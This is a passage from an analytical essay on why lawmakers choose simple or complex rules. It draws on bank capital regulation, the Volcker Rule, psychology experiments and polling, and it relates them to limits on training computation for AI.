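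This history suggests that a conspicuous line can last, but it is weaker evidence that legislators will choose one. No legislature created the taboo, and governments also feared retaliation. Schelling acknowledged that the sixty years might have been "stunning good fortune". A conspicuous line can also be in the wrong place, and it becomes harder to move once many people have settled on it.

### Who can check the experts

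Firms usually know more about the dangers they create than officials do. This makes capture easier, meaning that officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. McCubbins and colleagues point out that an agency depends more on well-organised interest groups if it lacks the money to do its own research and must meet a high standard of proof in court. A regime that requires a lot of information may therefore give influence to those who already have it.

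The Basel accords, international agreements on how much capital banks must hold, are an example. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) describe how the first accord sorted loans and other assets into five broad risk classes, so that anyone could calculate the requirement with pen and paper. Later versions let banks use their own models to estimate risk, and the number of calculations for a large, complex bank rose from single figures to several million. Haldane and Madouros think this detail gave banks "near-limitless scope for arbitrage", meaning that banks could rearrange their business to reduce the measured risk but not the actual risk.

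Kwak wrote on the blog The Baseline Scenario in 2012 that the usual case for a simple limit on bank borrowing is that it is easier for supervisors to monitor and harder for banks to game. He doubted that governments would pay for enough regulators to keep up with the banks. He also warned that giving supervisors more discretion would increase both the risk of regulatory capture and the rewards for it.

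Resistance to capture is a good reason to want a simple rule, but it doesn't explain how one gets enacted. A firm that can influence a regulator can usually lobby a legislature too, and if the rule rests on a single number, the firm's lobbyists know exactly what to attack. Resistance to capture will help a simple rule get adopted only if outsiders who distrust the industry have enough votes.

### Leaving the hard part to someone else

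Fiorina's *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1981) surveyed explanations of why legislators set up agencies instead of writing laws for courts to enforce directly. One was that legislators want to avoid the burdens of regulating, including the political ones. Fiorina drew no firm conclusions, but he doubted the familiar excuse that modern problems are too complex for legislators. He thought they found time to deal with complexity when they had a reason to.

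The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published this account of the Clean Air Act in one of its magazines. Legislators promised the public healthy air, took credit for the promise and left the details to the EPA, and the act passed almost unanimously. The agency then found that it could not meet the deadlines without drastic steps such as taking most cars off the road in Southern California. Legislators blamed it both for missing the deadlines and for the burdens it imposed.

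McCubbins and colleagues describe a Congress that worries about losing control of the agency, while the Cato article describes one that is glad to let the agency take the blame. Both could be right, because legislators may want to influence the results without being held responsible for them. The extra procedures of 1977 gave them some influence and some protection from blame.

Vague delegation doesn't necessarily keep the law short, because the agency still has to tell people what to do, and the text it writes can be far longer than the statute. Schoenbrod, a law professor who wants courts to limit delegation, called it a "time-honored misconception" that delegation produces concise laws and that ending it would produce long, intrusive ones.

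### How a ban acquired a thousand pages

The Volcker Rule shows how this happens. After the 2008 financial crisis, Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed that banks should stop making risky trades for their own profit while the government insured their deposits. President Obama called this a "simple and common sense reform", and Congress included it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

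The Volcker Rule filled about ten pages of the Dodd-Frank Act. CFA Institute's *Volcker Rule* (2011) reported that the regulators' first proposal was almost 300 pages long and asked more than 1,300 questions on nearly 400 topics. Volcker's reaction was "I don't like it, but there it is". Five agencies approved the final version in December 2013, and Fortune's *The Volcker Rule complexity trumps common sense* (2013) counted 71 pages of rule and 892 pages of explanation.

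Much of the difficulty came from exceptions, because Congress still wanted banks to buy and sell securities for their customers and to protect themselves against losses. A bank that buys bonds because a customer may want them tomorrow can look like a bank that is betting on the price, so regulators needed a way to tell them apart. Mayhew's theory helps explain why exceptions are so common. He counted narrow tax loopholes among the small benefits that legislators can claim credit for, and he noted that interest groups, unlike most voters, can follow what happens in committee. A legislator can therefore please the public with a ban and a particular industry with an exception to it.

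The public took part in the Volcker Rule mostly by sending identical letters. CLMR's *Gaming the System* reports that the government's first request for comments brought about 8,000 letters. Roughly 6,550 were identical and called for strong implementation, and the other 1,450 came from banks and other market participants, economists, members of Congress and members of the public. Identical letters can show officials that many people care, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a particular trade counts as speculation.

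One response was to drop the detail. According to American Banker's *The Volcker Rule Needs a Back to Basics Makeover*, Sheila Bair, a former chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wanted regulators to state the principle, make boards and managers responsible for following it, and have examiners test transactions. Her version would have been much shorter but would have moved the law towards a standard.

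### What page counts measure

Haldane and Madouros collected figures that seem to refute any claim that simple rules usually win.

| Text | Year | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 1988 | 30 |
| Basel II | 2004 | 347 |
| Basel III | 2010 | 616 |
| Glass-Steagall Act | 1933 | 37 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | 2010 | 848 |

Dodd-Frank also called for almost 400 rules. By July 2012 agencies had finished a third of them, which took up 8,843 pages. Haldane and Madouros projected that the final total would be about 30,000 pages.

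These comparisons exaggerate the growth somewhat. The 616 pages for Basel III include Basel II and its amendments, Basel II.5, so only about 270 pages were new since 2004. The 616 pages also cover subjects beyond the original capital requirement, including a limit on leverage, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets without weighing their risk. That limit is a simple rule, but adding it made the rulebook longer. Glass-Steagall was only one part of the response to the Great Depression, and other laws created new agencies, whereas Dodd-Frank put many subjects into one statute. Counting the Volcker Rule's explanation as part of the rule makes it more than thirteen times as long.

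In other respects, page counts understate complexity. A single paragraph that lets a bank use its own risk model barely lengthens an accord but may require millions of calculations. Haldane and Madouros therefore also counted what banks had to report. British returns had around 150 entries in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012. The quarterly returns of American bank holding companies grew from 547 spreadsheet columns in 1986 to 2,271 in 2011. More recently, Katz and colleagues counted cross-references in statutes, another measure of complexity besides length.

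None of these measures shows how many facts decide a case. A better one would count how many facts each firm in a sample must establish to know what the law requires of it. On that measure, Basel II would still be far more complex than Basel I for a large bank, but much of Dodd-Frank would be irrelevant to any given firm.

Crises explain part of the growth. Haldane and Madouros describe how regulation expands after each one, and blame avoidance may explain why nobody removes the old rules: a politician who repeals a safeguard will be an easy target after the next disaster. But the growth from 30 pages to 347 came before the 2008 crisis, and it was a response to the poor congruence of a simple rule. Basel I treated very different loans as equally risky, so banks could choose the riskier ones without needing more capital. Critics complained that the accord was too blunt, and regulators replaced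 it with one that distinguished more finely between risks.

### The headline and the small print

One way to reconcile the theories is that simple rules attract publicity and win the first vote, then become complex during implementation. The Volcker Rule fits this well. The Clean Air Act fits if legislators were voting for a simple promise, since Congress left much of the content to the agency. Dodd-Frank as a whole fits less well, because it was already 848 pages long when legislators voted for it.

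Basel I is a clearer exception. It was simple when regulators agreed on it and stayed simple when governments implemented it, in just 18 pages in the United States and 13 in Britain. Amendments made it complex only years later. The age limit for airline pilots is an even better exception, because it still depended on a single fact after Congress changed the age.

Two differences may explain why the pilots' rule stayed simple and the bank rules did not. The aviation agency refused every individual request for an exemption, so there were no exceptions to write into the rule. Banks could also change what they owned to look safer under the rules, while pilots could not change their age. Each time banks did this, regulators had a reason to add detail. A handful of cases, mostly American and mostly about finance, can't establish how general this pattern is. But they do suggest that a simple rule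 is more likely to stay simple if it depends on something people can't easily change. Developers can change how they use computation, so a rule based on it may be harder to keep simple than one based on age.

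## Experiments and surveys: how people judge simple and complex policies

Legislators may choose a short rule for strategic reasons, but they and their voters might also find short rules more convincing. Psychologists have studied several habits of thought that could have this effect. Most of their experiments deal with related questions, such as how people explain an illness or whom they trust with money, so applying the results to safety law requires further argument.

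### Answering an easier question

In 2002 Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described a habit they called attribute substitution. A person faced with a hard question answers a related, easier one that comes to mind, without noticing the switch.

Suppose a legislator has to decide whether a new AI model is dangerous. That depends on what the model can do, who will have access to it and how well its safeguards work. The model's size is much easier to find out, because it is a single number and the developer may have announced it. The legislator learns that the model is enormous, feels alarmed, and mistakes the alarm for a judgement about danger. The legislator has now replaced the question of whether the model is dangerous with the question of whether it is large, so a limit on training computation looks like a direct answer to the problem.

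People can support a size limit without confusing size with danger. Suppose that ten of 100 models are large, and that four of the large models and six of the small ones are dangerous. A size limit would catch four of the ten dangerous models, miss the other six, and also catch six harmless ones. A legislator who knows this might still vote for the limit because inspectors can check it, and then look for another way to deal with the six small models. A legislator who confuses size with danger would also vote for it, but would think it had dealt with the danger. We can't tell from their votes which of them made the mistake. An experiment could test for it by giving people a model's size along with decisive safety test results and seeing whether the size still affected their answers.

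AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, argues that governments do something similar when they regulate a new technology as if it were an old one. Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-powered road vehicle with a red flag. AEI argues that lawmakers were worried about horses bolting, which machines were much less likely to do, and that today's lawmakers risk treating chatbots like older data-processing tools. The flag rule was easy to check but poorly matched to the danger. However, the commentary doesn't test what lawmakers were thinking, and a lawmaker who knowingly copies a familiar law has not substituted one question for another in Kahneman and Frederick's sense.

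### One cause or two

People also seem to favour explanations with fewer causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, or two other diseases could cause one each. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96 per cent of those who faced this choice picked the single disease. This is a sensible guess, since catching two diseases is usually less likely than catching one.

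A second experiment told 144 students how common each disease was. In the most lopsided version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the two common diseases occur independently, about 67 per cent of aliens have both, compared with 7 per cent who have the single disease. The two-disease explanation is therefore ten times as likely, yet over a third of the students who saw these figures chose the single disease.

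Lombrozo used the results from eight sets of figures to estimate how strongly the students preferred the simpler explanation. As a group, they behaved as if it had started out about four times as likely as the complex one, before they took the figures into account. They then gave the figures roughly the right weight. So if two diseases were actually twice as likely as one, the students acted as if one disease were twice as likely as two. The complex explanation had to be about four times as likely before they treated the two explanations as equally likely.

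If people think about accidents in the same way, they may blame one cause when there were two. For example, criminals might misuse an AI model both because it is very capable and because its developer failed to control access. Someone who blames only the model's capability may think a limit on training would have been enough. But none of the students chose a policy, so this is a guess about how the habit would affect policy choices.

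In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, people could overcome their preference for simple explanations when the information clearly showed that the complex one was more likely. In an earlier study that Lombrozo describes, Lagnado directly told 20 computer science students how likely each explanation was, and most chose the more likely one. A safety agency that wants support for several safeguards may therefore do better to state how often accidents have several causes than to publish separate figures and leave people to combine them.

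What people count as simple also matters. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found in four experiments that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes and don't much mind how many causes there are in total. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference was strong when one or two causes had to explain two separate effects, weaker when they had to explain one effect, and reversed under another arrangement. A safety plan with many parts might therefore seem simple enough if one idea explains all of them.

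### Thinking that one understands a policy

A short rule might also appeal to people because they feel they understand it. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested how people's sense that they understand a policy changes when they are asked to explain it in detail. They recruited 198 Americans online and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax, a higher retirement age and tradable permits for carbon emissions. Each person then tried to explain step by step how two of the policies would work, and rated their understanding of those two again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

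Opinions also became slightly more moderate. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (most strongly for or against), the average among people who gave their position twice fell from 1.41 to 1.28. A second experiment analysed 112 people. Some were asked to list reasons for their position instead of explaining how the policy worked, and their positions did not change. In a third experiment, participants received a 20-cent bonus that they could give to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest views, people who had tried to explain the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

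Later researchers confirmed only part of this. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Participants again said they understood less after trying to explain a policy, but their opinions were as extreme as before. FORRT's online record of replications, in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists another failed replication, by Walker and colleagues in 2023. In that larger study, people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy.

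The surviving result, that people overrate their understanding, doesn't clearly favour simple rules. Fernbach and colleagues found the same drop in understanding for all six policies, although a flat tax and a higher retirement age are far easier to state than a market in carbon permits. People may know exactly what a rule says and still have little idea what it will do. The illusion could even help a complicated regime, since voters who wrongly think they understand it have less reason to object. A simple rule would gain an advantage only if its opponents found it harder to make people notice their ignorance than opponents of the complicated one did. Even then, the replications suggest that people might keep their opinions.

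### Getting one risk down to zero

A ban is meant to remove a danger completely, while a regulator usually promises to reduce it. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, asked whether people give extra weight to complete removal. Unusually for this kind of research, they surveyed people who make and apply laws. Replies came from 104 legislators or their staff and 89 retired and semi-retired judges, as well as economists, environmentalists, waste-policy experts and company heads.

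One question described landfills that would cause eight cases of cancer a year in a larger city and four in a smaller one. Respondents ranked three ways of spending a limited budget.

| Plan | Cases left in larger city | Cases left in smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean both sites partly | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Clean the smaller site completely | 6, or 7 in the second version | 0 | 6, or 5 in the second version |
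| Concentrate on the larger site | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the first version, all three plans prevented the same number of cases, and 18 per cent of respondents ranked complete cleanup first. In the second version, complete cleanup prevented one case fewer. Anyone who wanted to prevent the most cancer should have ranked it last, but 42 per cent did not, and Baron and colleagues counted all of them as biased towards zero risk. Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste-policy experts least often.

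These figures do not show a widespread preference for complete cleanup. Only 18 per cent put it first, whereas someone who ranked the three plans at random would do so a third of the time. In the second version, only 11 per cent thought the worse plan was best. Still, the results show that many people, including some legislators, fail to penalise a plan that eliminates one risk but results in more harm overall. *Baseline Risk and Preference for Reductions in Risk-to-Life* (Horowitz and Carson, 1993) describes a survey in which people preferred to reduce risks that started out higher, so the appeal of eliminating a small risk is not universal.

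Fear may strengthen that appeal. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people's concern changes little even if the probability of harm changes a lot. A frightened person would see little value in a safeguard that cuts a risk from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, but great value in one that removes it. This would make a ban on a frightening technology more appealing, if people believed the ban would work.

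### What legislators and judges did with particular cases

The same questionnaire also contains contrary evidence. Baron and colleagues described eight cases in which a company's waste had contaminated groundwater, and asked how the company and the government should split the cleanup cost. In one case the company had broken government standards, in another it had met them, in another it had met them and used the best technology available, and in another it had dumped the waste before any law existed. The researchers then looked for respondents whose answers fitted one of two simple rules.

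| Group | Company always pays everything (%) | Company pays only if it broke standards (%) | Anything in between (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 15 | 8 | 77 |
| Judges | 12 | 7 | 81 |
| Economists | 20 | 24 | 56 |
| Waste-policy experts | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| All six groups | 18 | 11 | 71 |

Legislators and judges were the two groups least attached to either simple rule. On average, legislators made the company pay 97 per cent of the cost if it had broken the standards, 63 per cent if it had met them, and 40 per cent if it had also used the best technology. They considered several facts and assigned partial blame, much as a court would under a flexible legal standard.

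American law used a simpler rule. The Superfund Act of 1980 made companies liable for old waste sites even if they had followed all the regulations of the day, so the government had to prove only that a company was involved. Few of the legislators in the survey would have applied that rule consistently. They were not the Congress of 1980, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about explaining a law by what legislators find intuitively fair. Congress dropped the question of blame because it wanted the government to be able to recover its costs and get sites cleaned up quickly.

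The survey has serious limits as evidence about officials. Only about 9 per cent of the legislators who received the questionnaire returned it. The survey also presented cases one at a time, which encourages people to notice the differences between them. These legislators might have wanted a simpler rule if they had been drafting a law that a small staff had to enforce at thousands of sites.

A questionnaire by Baron and colleagues gives only indirect evidence of why bans may be easier to defend than taxes, because it did not ask respondents to choose between the two. A pollution tax is meant to give firms a reason to change what they do. In two of the cases, respondents were told how companies would react to a higher payment. In one, companies would adopt cleaner technology, and in the other they would stop making a product that was highly beneficial to people. More than three-quarters of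 respondents charged the company the same amount in both. If most people treat payment as a matter of responsibility and ignore its effect on behaviour, the main argument for a tax will not persuade them, whereas a ban does not need that argument.

About half the respondents also preferred making a company clean up its own harmless waste to making it spend the same money cleaning up someone else's dangerous waste. "Clean up your own mess" is easy to state and apply, but in this example it leaves the public exposed to the dangerous site. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that the law may have good reasons for the principle. A company that can choose which mess to clean up may have less reason to avoid making one.

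### Trusting people who stick to a rule

Politicians who support a ban might benefit if voters trust people with fixed principles. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested this with a dilemma in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers is to push a large man in front of it. Participants met one person who refused because killing is simply wrong (deontological reasoning), and another who would push him because five lives are worth more than one (consequentialist or utilitarian reasoning).

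Participants then decided how much money to hand to each person, who could keep it or return some. In a hypothetical version, 219 people handed over 63 per cent of their money to the person who refused to push and 40 per cent to the other. In a version with real money, 144 people each met only one of the two, and they handed over 59 and 40 per cent. The gap narrowed to 67 against 56 per cent when the dilemma involved opening a trapdoor instead of pushing the man by hand, so some of the distrust may come from the thought of physical violence.

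FORRT's entry on *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists a successful replication from 2017. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) obtained a different result with a new dilemma. Gas is leaking into a hospital room full of patients, and a doctor can save them by letting it flow into a room with one soldier. The researchers analysed answers from 930 people, each of whom met eight partners. Participants mostly trusted partners who had made the choice they would have made themselves. Most would have sacrificed the soldier, so the utilitarian partners were trusted more overall.

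This study used variations on a single story and excluded a third of its 1,400 participants, mostly for failing a comprehension question that may have been confusing. The exclusions made little difference to the main result, and Bostyn and colleagues found the same pattern when they rechecked their own pilot data on the trolley dilemma. Everett's team had looked for this pattern in 2016 and found that participants who would have pushed the man generally trusted both people about equally. In both sets of results, the person who follows the rule has an advantage when most people accept the rule, but the results differ on how well that person does with people who don't accept it.

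Pizarro doubted that people were rewarding obedience to rules as such. According to Newswise, he thought they valued the respect for other people's wishes that such rules demand, not "sticklers for the letter of the law". A later experiment supports him. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, a study of 23,929 people in 22 countries, found that leaders lost trust when they endorsed harming some people to help others during the COVID-19 pandemic, but gained trust when they endorsed caring about everyone equally, which is also a utilitarian idea. A politician who proposes to ban a dangerous technology may therefore earn trust by seeming unwilling to gamble with people's lives. A strict regulator could give the same impression, while a fixed numerical limit that accepts some deaths might not.

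### Expecting a vague law to be kind

Vague standards may also appeal to people because they expect the standards to be read in their favour. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) draws on experiments in which people read the same facts about a lawsuit but played different sides. Participants thought the facts favoured whichever side they played. By the same reasoning, a fast driver will tend to think that "drive reasonably" permits fast driving. This fits Hanson's observation that drivers expect police discretion to work in their favour.

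This bias could make a standard in an AI law easier to adopt but harder to enforce. Each developer can support a duty to keep risk "acceptably low" because it believes its own models already qualify. If the regulator disagrees, the developer will be sincerely surprised and more likely to fight the decision in court. A limit stated as a number of computing operations leaves much less room for this bias, so a developer that expects to exceed it will know from the start that it should oppose the bill.

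Korobkin also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. A judge who knows an accident happened may decide the operator took an unreasonable risk, even if the risk looked small at the time. This would make standards harsher than lawmakers intended and give officials another reason to fear blame for a judgement that goes wrong. But in the waste survey, respondents who learned that later research had exposed a flaw in a company's technology did not make the company pay more. The bias may matter less when people know clearly what the company could have known.

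### Reading a poll about AI

Pollsters ask people more directly what they want governments to do about AI, but the answers depend heavily on the choices offered. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people say yes when asked whether governments should ban the most powerful AI systems, and 700 say yes when asked whether independent experts should oversee them. At least 300 people must have said yes to both. Campaigners for each policy can truthfully report a majority, but neither result shows which policy people would choose if they could have only one.

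The wording can also blur the difference between simple and complex policies. "Ban it until scientists agree that it is safe" sounds almost as simple as "ban it", but somebody has to decide which scientists count and how much agreement is enough, so in practice it is closer to a licensing regime run by experts. Respondents who support the conditional ban may be supporting the kind of judgement that a simple rule is meant to avoid. A "pause" could be either kind of policy, depending on whether it ends on a fixed date or when someone judges the danger to have passed.

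A ban is also usually stricter than the alternatives, which makes it hard to tell whether people like it because it is simple or because it is strict. A pollster could separate these by giving different groups of respondents one of four policies:

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple rule** | License only training runs above a very high limit | License training runs above a low limit |
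| **Expert judgement** | Let experts block a model if they find it clearly dangerous | Let experts block a model unless they find it clearly safe |

If support rose with a law's strictness but hardly changed with its form, that would mean people want strictness and care little about form. The psychological experiments have the same weakness, because they don't separate the appeal of a simple rule from the appeal of other qualities. Complete cleanup of a landfill is thorough as well as simple, and the person who refuses to push the man is gentle as well as principled.

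Even a well-designed poll measures only one of the things that get a law passed, which is whether voters would accept it. That matters to a legislator who fears losing votes, but passage also depends on whether voters care enough to choose a candidate over the issue, whether legislators know what voters think, and whether an industry can stop the bill in committee. Support may also rise after a law passes because people get used to it, and a single poll taken afterwards would make it look as if public demand had produced the law. Researchers could learn more by sending legislators two equally strict versions of a bill, one with a fixed limit and one with expert judgement, and comparing their answers with their later votes on real bills.

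## Statistical tests: simple and complex rules for banks

Hundreds of banks failed during and after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Researchers can use figures from just before the crisis to test whether a simple or a complicated safety ratio was better at identifying the banks that failed.

### Two ratios for one bank

Suppose a small bank has £100 million of assets and £4 million of capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses. Its leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total assets, or 4 per cent. (A higher ratio means a safer bank, although people also use "highly leveraged" to mean the opposite.)

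To get the risk-weighted ratio, a regulator first multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its estimated risk.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | £40 million | 0% | £0 |
| Mortgages | £40 million | 50% | £20 million |
| Business loans | £20 million | 100% | £20 million |
| Total | £100 million | | £40 million |

A bank with £4 million of capital and £40 million of risk-weighted assets has a risk-weighted ratio of 10 per cent. If the bank sells £30 million of its bonds and lends the money to businesses, its risk-weighted assets rise to £70 million and the ratio falls to 5.7 per cent. Its leverage ratio stays at 4 per cent, even though the bank is now much riskier.

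The weights can also mislead. A second bank with £90 million of bonds, £10 million of business loans and £1 million of capital also has a risk-weighted ratio of 10 per cent, but its leverage ratio is 1 per cent. A 2 per cent fall in the value of its supposedly riskless bonds would bankrupt it.

The weights for mortgages and business loans in this example come from Basel I, the 1988 accord. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) explains that Basel I required £8 of capital against any £100 business loan. Under Basel II, banks without their own risk models needed between £1.60 and £12 of capital for the same loan, depending on the borrower's credit rating. Banks with their own models estimated how likely each group of borrowers was to default and put that estimate into a formula. Regulators designed the formula so that a bank's losses would exceed its capital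 only once in a thousand years.

### Large banks and small banks

Haldane and Madouros tested both ratios on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 failed, meaning the authorities had to wind them up or rescue them. The leverage ratio was on average 1.2 percentage points lower in the banks that failed than in the survivors, a statistically significant difference. The risk-weighted ratio did not differ significantly between the two groups. When Haldane and Madouros included both ratios in one model, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure. Their estimates imply that each extra percentage point of leverage ratio was associated with roughly 30 per cent lower odds of failure.

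The losing measure was itself fairly simple. Aikman and colleagues, who worked with the same data, point out that banks still reported their 2006 figures using Basel I's few broad categories. The test therefore can't show how well Basel II's complex models would have done.

For 45 of the banks, Haldane and Madouros also tested the ratio of the stock-market value of a bank's shares to its unweighted assets. This ratio explained about ten times as much of the pattern of failures as the Basel ratio did. A share price is easy to look up, but it reflects the judgements of many investors who may have studied the bank closely, so this result is weaker evidence for the value of simplicity.

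The ranking reversed in a second test, on about 8,500 American banks, most of them small. Of these, 442 went into receivership. The risk-weighted ratio predicted which banks failed, but the leverage ratio on its own did not. When the model included both ratios, a higher leverage ratio was associated with more failures. If two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must hold riskier assets, so this result reflected the asset risk that the weights are meant to capture.

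Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. The United States already had a legal limit on leverage, and banks may have responded to it by buying riskier assets. Alternatively, risk weights may work better for small banks that make ordinary loans. If the first explanation is right, the leverage ratio becomes a worse guide once the law enforces it, but if the second is right, it can remain a good guide for large, complicated banks.

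### How more information can make a worse forecast

Supervisors often judge a bank by its capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity (its ability to find cash quickly). Haldane and Madouros built a model that combined one indicator of each. They fitted it to a random sample of 100 American banks, used it to predict failures among about 4,300 others, and repeated this 10,000 times with different samples.

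The model predicted worse than each of its five indicators alone. It even did worse than a constant that gives every bank the same chance of failing. When fitted to 1,000 banks, it predicted better than the constant but still worse than the liquidity indicator, which was the share of a bank's assets held in cash, deposits with other banks and government bonds.

The cause is over-fitting, which means fitting a model to coincidences in the data as if they were lasting patterns. About 5 per cent of the American banks failed, so a typical sample of 100 contains only five failures. If three of those five happen to have high running costs, the model will give high costs a large weight and raise false alarms about other banks with high costs. A model with more weights to estimate can fit more of these coincidences.

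Statisticians divide a model's expected error into three parts:

**prediction error = bias² + variance + noise**

Bias is the error a model makes because it is too simple to match reality. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is the part of the error that no model could predict. Extra indicators usually reduce bias but increase variance, and when data are scarce the increase can outweigh the reduction. Aikman and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a statistician has to reconstruct a curve based on London's daily temperatures in 2000 from 30 noisy readings. A slightly too simple curve came closer to the truth than a very flexible one, which fitted the noise.

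When data are scarce, a simplified model can predict better than the correct one. Haldane and Madouros created an artificial market, so they knew the true model, but they still had to estimate its parameters from a sample. A simplified model predicted the market's price swings better until the sample exceeded 400 years of daily data.

The constant's better score than the five-indicator model is less impressive than it seems, because it depends on how Haldane and Madouros measured error. They squared each model's errors, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose that five of 100 banks will fail. A constant of 5 per cent produces squared errors that add up to 4.75. Now suppose that a model gives ten banks a 90 per cent chance of failing, including four of the five that will fail, and gives the rest a 1 per cent chance. Its squared errors add up to about 5.9, which is a worse score.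 Yet a supervisor with time to inspect only ten banks would much prefer the model, because the constant gives every bank the same risk.

### Would the capital have covered the losses?

Aikman and colleagues (2014) also tested the Basel rules more directly by estimating how often a bank that followed each rule would lose more than its required capital. They used default rates on company bonds from 1920 to 2011 to generate 100 artificial histories, and gave their imaginary bank a mix of loans similar to that of the big British banks.

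A bank that estimated default risk from the previous five years had too little capital in about 1 per cent of years, ten times as often as the formula's designers intended. After a calm period, its model lowered the capital requirement, so the bank held too little when defaults returned. Under Basel I and the version of Basel II that used credit ratings, the bank never ran short of capital.

The simpler rules were also stricter, since the bank using its own model held about two-thirds as much capital. To allow for this, the researchers scaled the credit-rating rule down until it required the same average amount of capital as the model, and the rule still did better than the model.

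However, the model did better than Basel I on the very riskiest loans, where losses exceeded capital in about 6 per cent of years under the model and 30 per cent under Basel I. The model also reached its intended failure rate across the whole portfolio once it had about 20 years of data. A simple floor that stopped the estimated chance of default from falling below half its historical average helped too. With that floor, the model left shortfalls only on the riskiest loans, and generally needed less capital than the rules based on fixed weights. The simulation therefore gives some support to a flexible rule with a fixed minimum. But it leaves out the important problem that real banks may adjust their models to lower their capital requirements.

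### One measure or several

In the journal version of *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) compared 11 indicators on 116 large banks in 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 had failed. For each indicator, they looked for the cut-off that best separated failed banks from survivors. They judged each cut-off by its hit rate (the share of failed banks it flagged) and its false-alarm rate (the share of survivors it flagged).

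The leverage ratio was among the best indicators. A cut-off of 4.15 per cent flagged 74 per cent of the banks that failed and 35 per cent of those that survived, a gap of 39 points. The best gap for the risk-weighted ratio was about 22 points. But the share of assets held in cash and government bonds, an equally simple measure, came joint last with a gap of about 14 points. Almost the same indicator beat the five-indicator model among small American banks. A regulator who wants a simple measure therefore still has to find out which one suits the firms it regulates.

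Aikman and colleagues also combined four indicators in a series of questions. Any bank with a leverage ratio below 4.1 per cent got a red flag, whatever its other figures. The rest faced a question about their market value and then two about how they funded their loans. The questions flagged 82 per cent of the banks that failed, but also half of those that survived. The first question caught the Swiss bank UBS, whose leverage ratio was only 1.7 per cent. The series missed the American bank Wachovia, which had a ratio of 5.6 per cent but had made many risky mortgage loans.

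The leverage ratio alone did slightly better than the four questions if a missed failure counts as no worse than a false alarm. The questions did better if a missed failure counts as worse, which is the more realistic assumption for a bank whose collapse could damage a whole economy.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off in *The more the merrier*, using three measures that regulators now apply together: the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio, and a stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's long-lasting sources of money with its hard-to-sell assets. They flagged a bank if it fell below the limit for any one measure. In a post about the paper, they report that among 76 large banks, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three measures if the regulator accepted catching fewer than 80 per cent of the failures. Above that level, the three measures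 together raised fewer false alarms than any single one.

They could also be more lenient. These are the limits that would have caught 85 per cent of the failures:

| | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Stable funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each measure used alone | 5.00% | 9.04% | 109% |
| All three used together | 4.15% | 5.52% | 76% |

Each limit can be lower in a set because it only has to catch the banks that the others miss.

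Three measures can never do worse than one on the data used to choose the limits, because a regulator can always set two of the limits so low that they catch no banks. The useful result is that the extra measures improved performance when the regulator wanted to miss very few failures. Buckmann and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in data from 2005.

This result is consistent with the failure of the five-indicator model because the two methods combine information differently. That model added its indicators into one score, so a bank's strength in one area could offset a weakness in another. With separate limits, one serious weakness is enough to flag a bank. Still, two of the three measures in the set use complicated weights, so the result favours a simple rule alongside other safeguards more than a simple rule on its own.

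Buckmann and colleagues also re-examined the American reversal. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better in North America, where regulators already limited leverage before the crisis, while the leverage ratio did better in the rest of the world, where regulators had relied on the risk-weighted ratio. Each ratio did worse where banks had been managing themselves to meet it. This fits Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, but the regions also differed in other ways, so it isn't proof that targeting was the cause. In both regions, the two ratios together predicted failure better than either did alone.

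### Where the simple rule goes wrong

A simple rule can miss risks that depend on how a bank's holdings interact. In *The Dog and the Boomerang*, Noss and Murphy describe a rule that international regulators tried in 2012 for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The rule required capital equal to a fixed percentage of the contracts' total face value.

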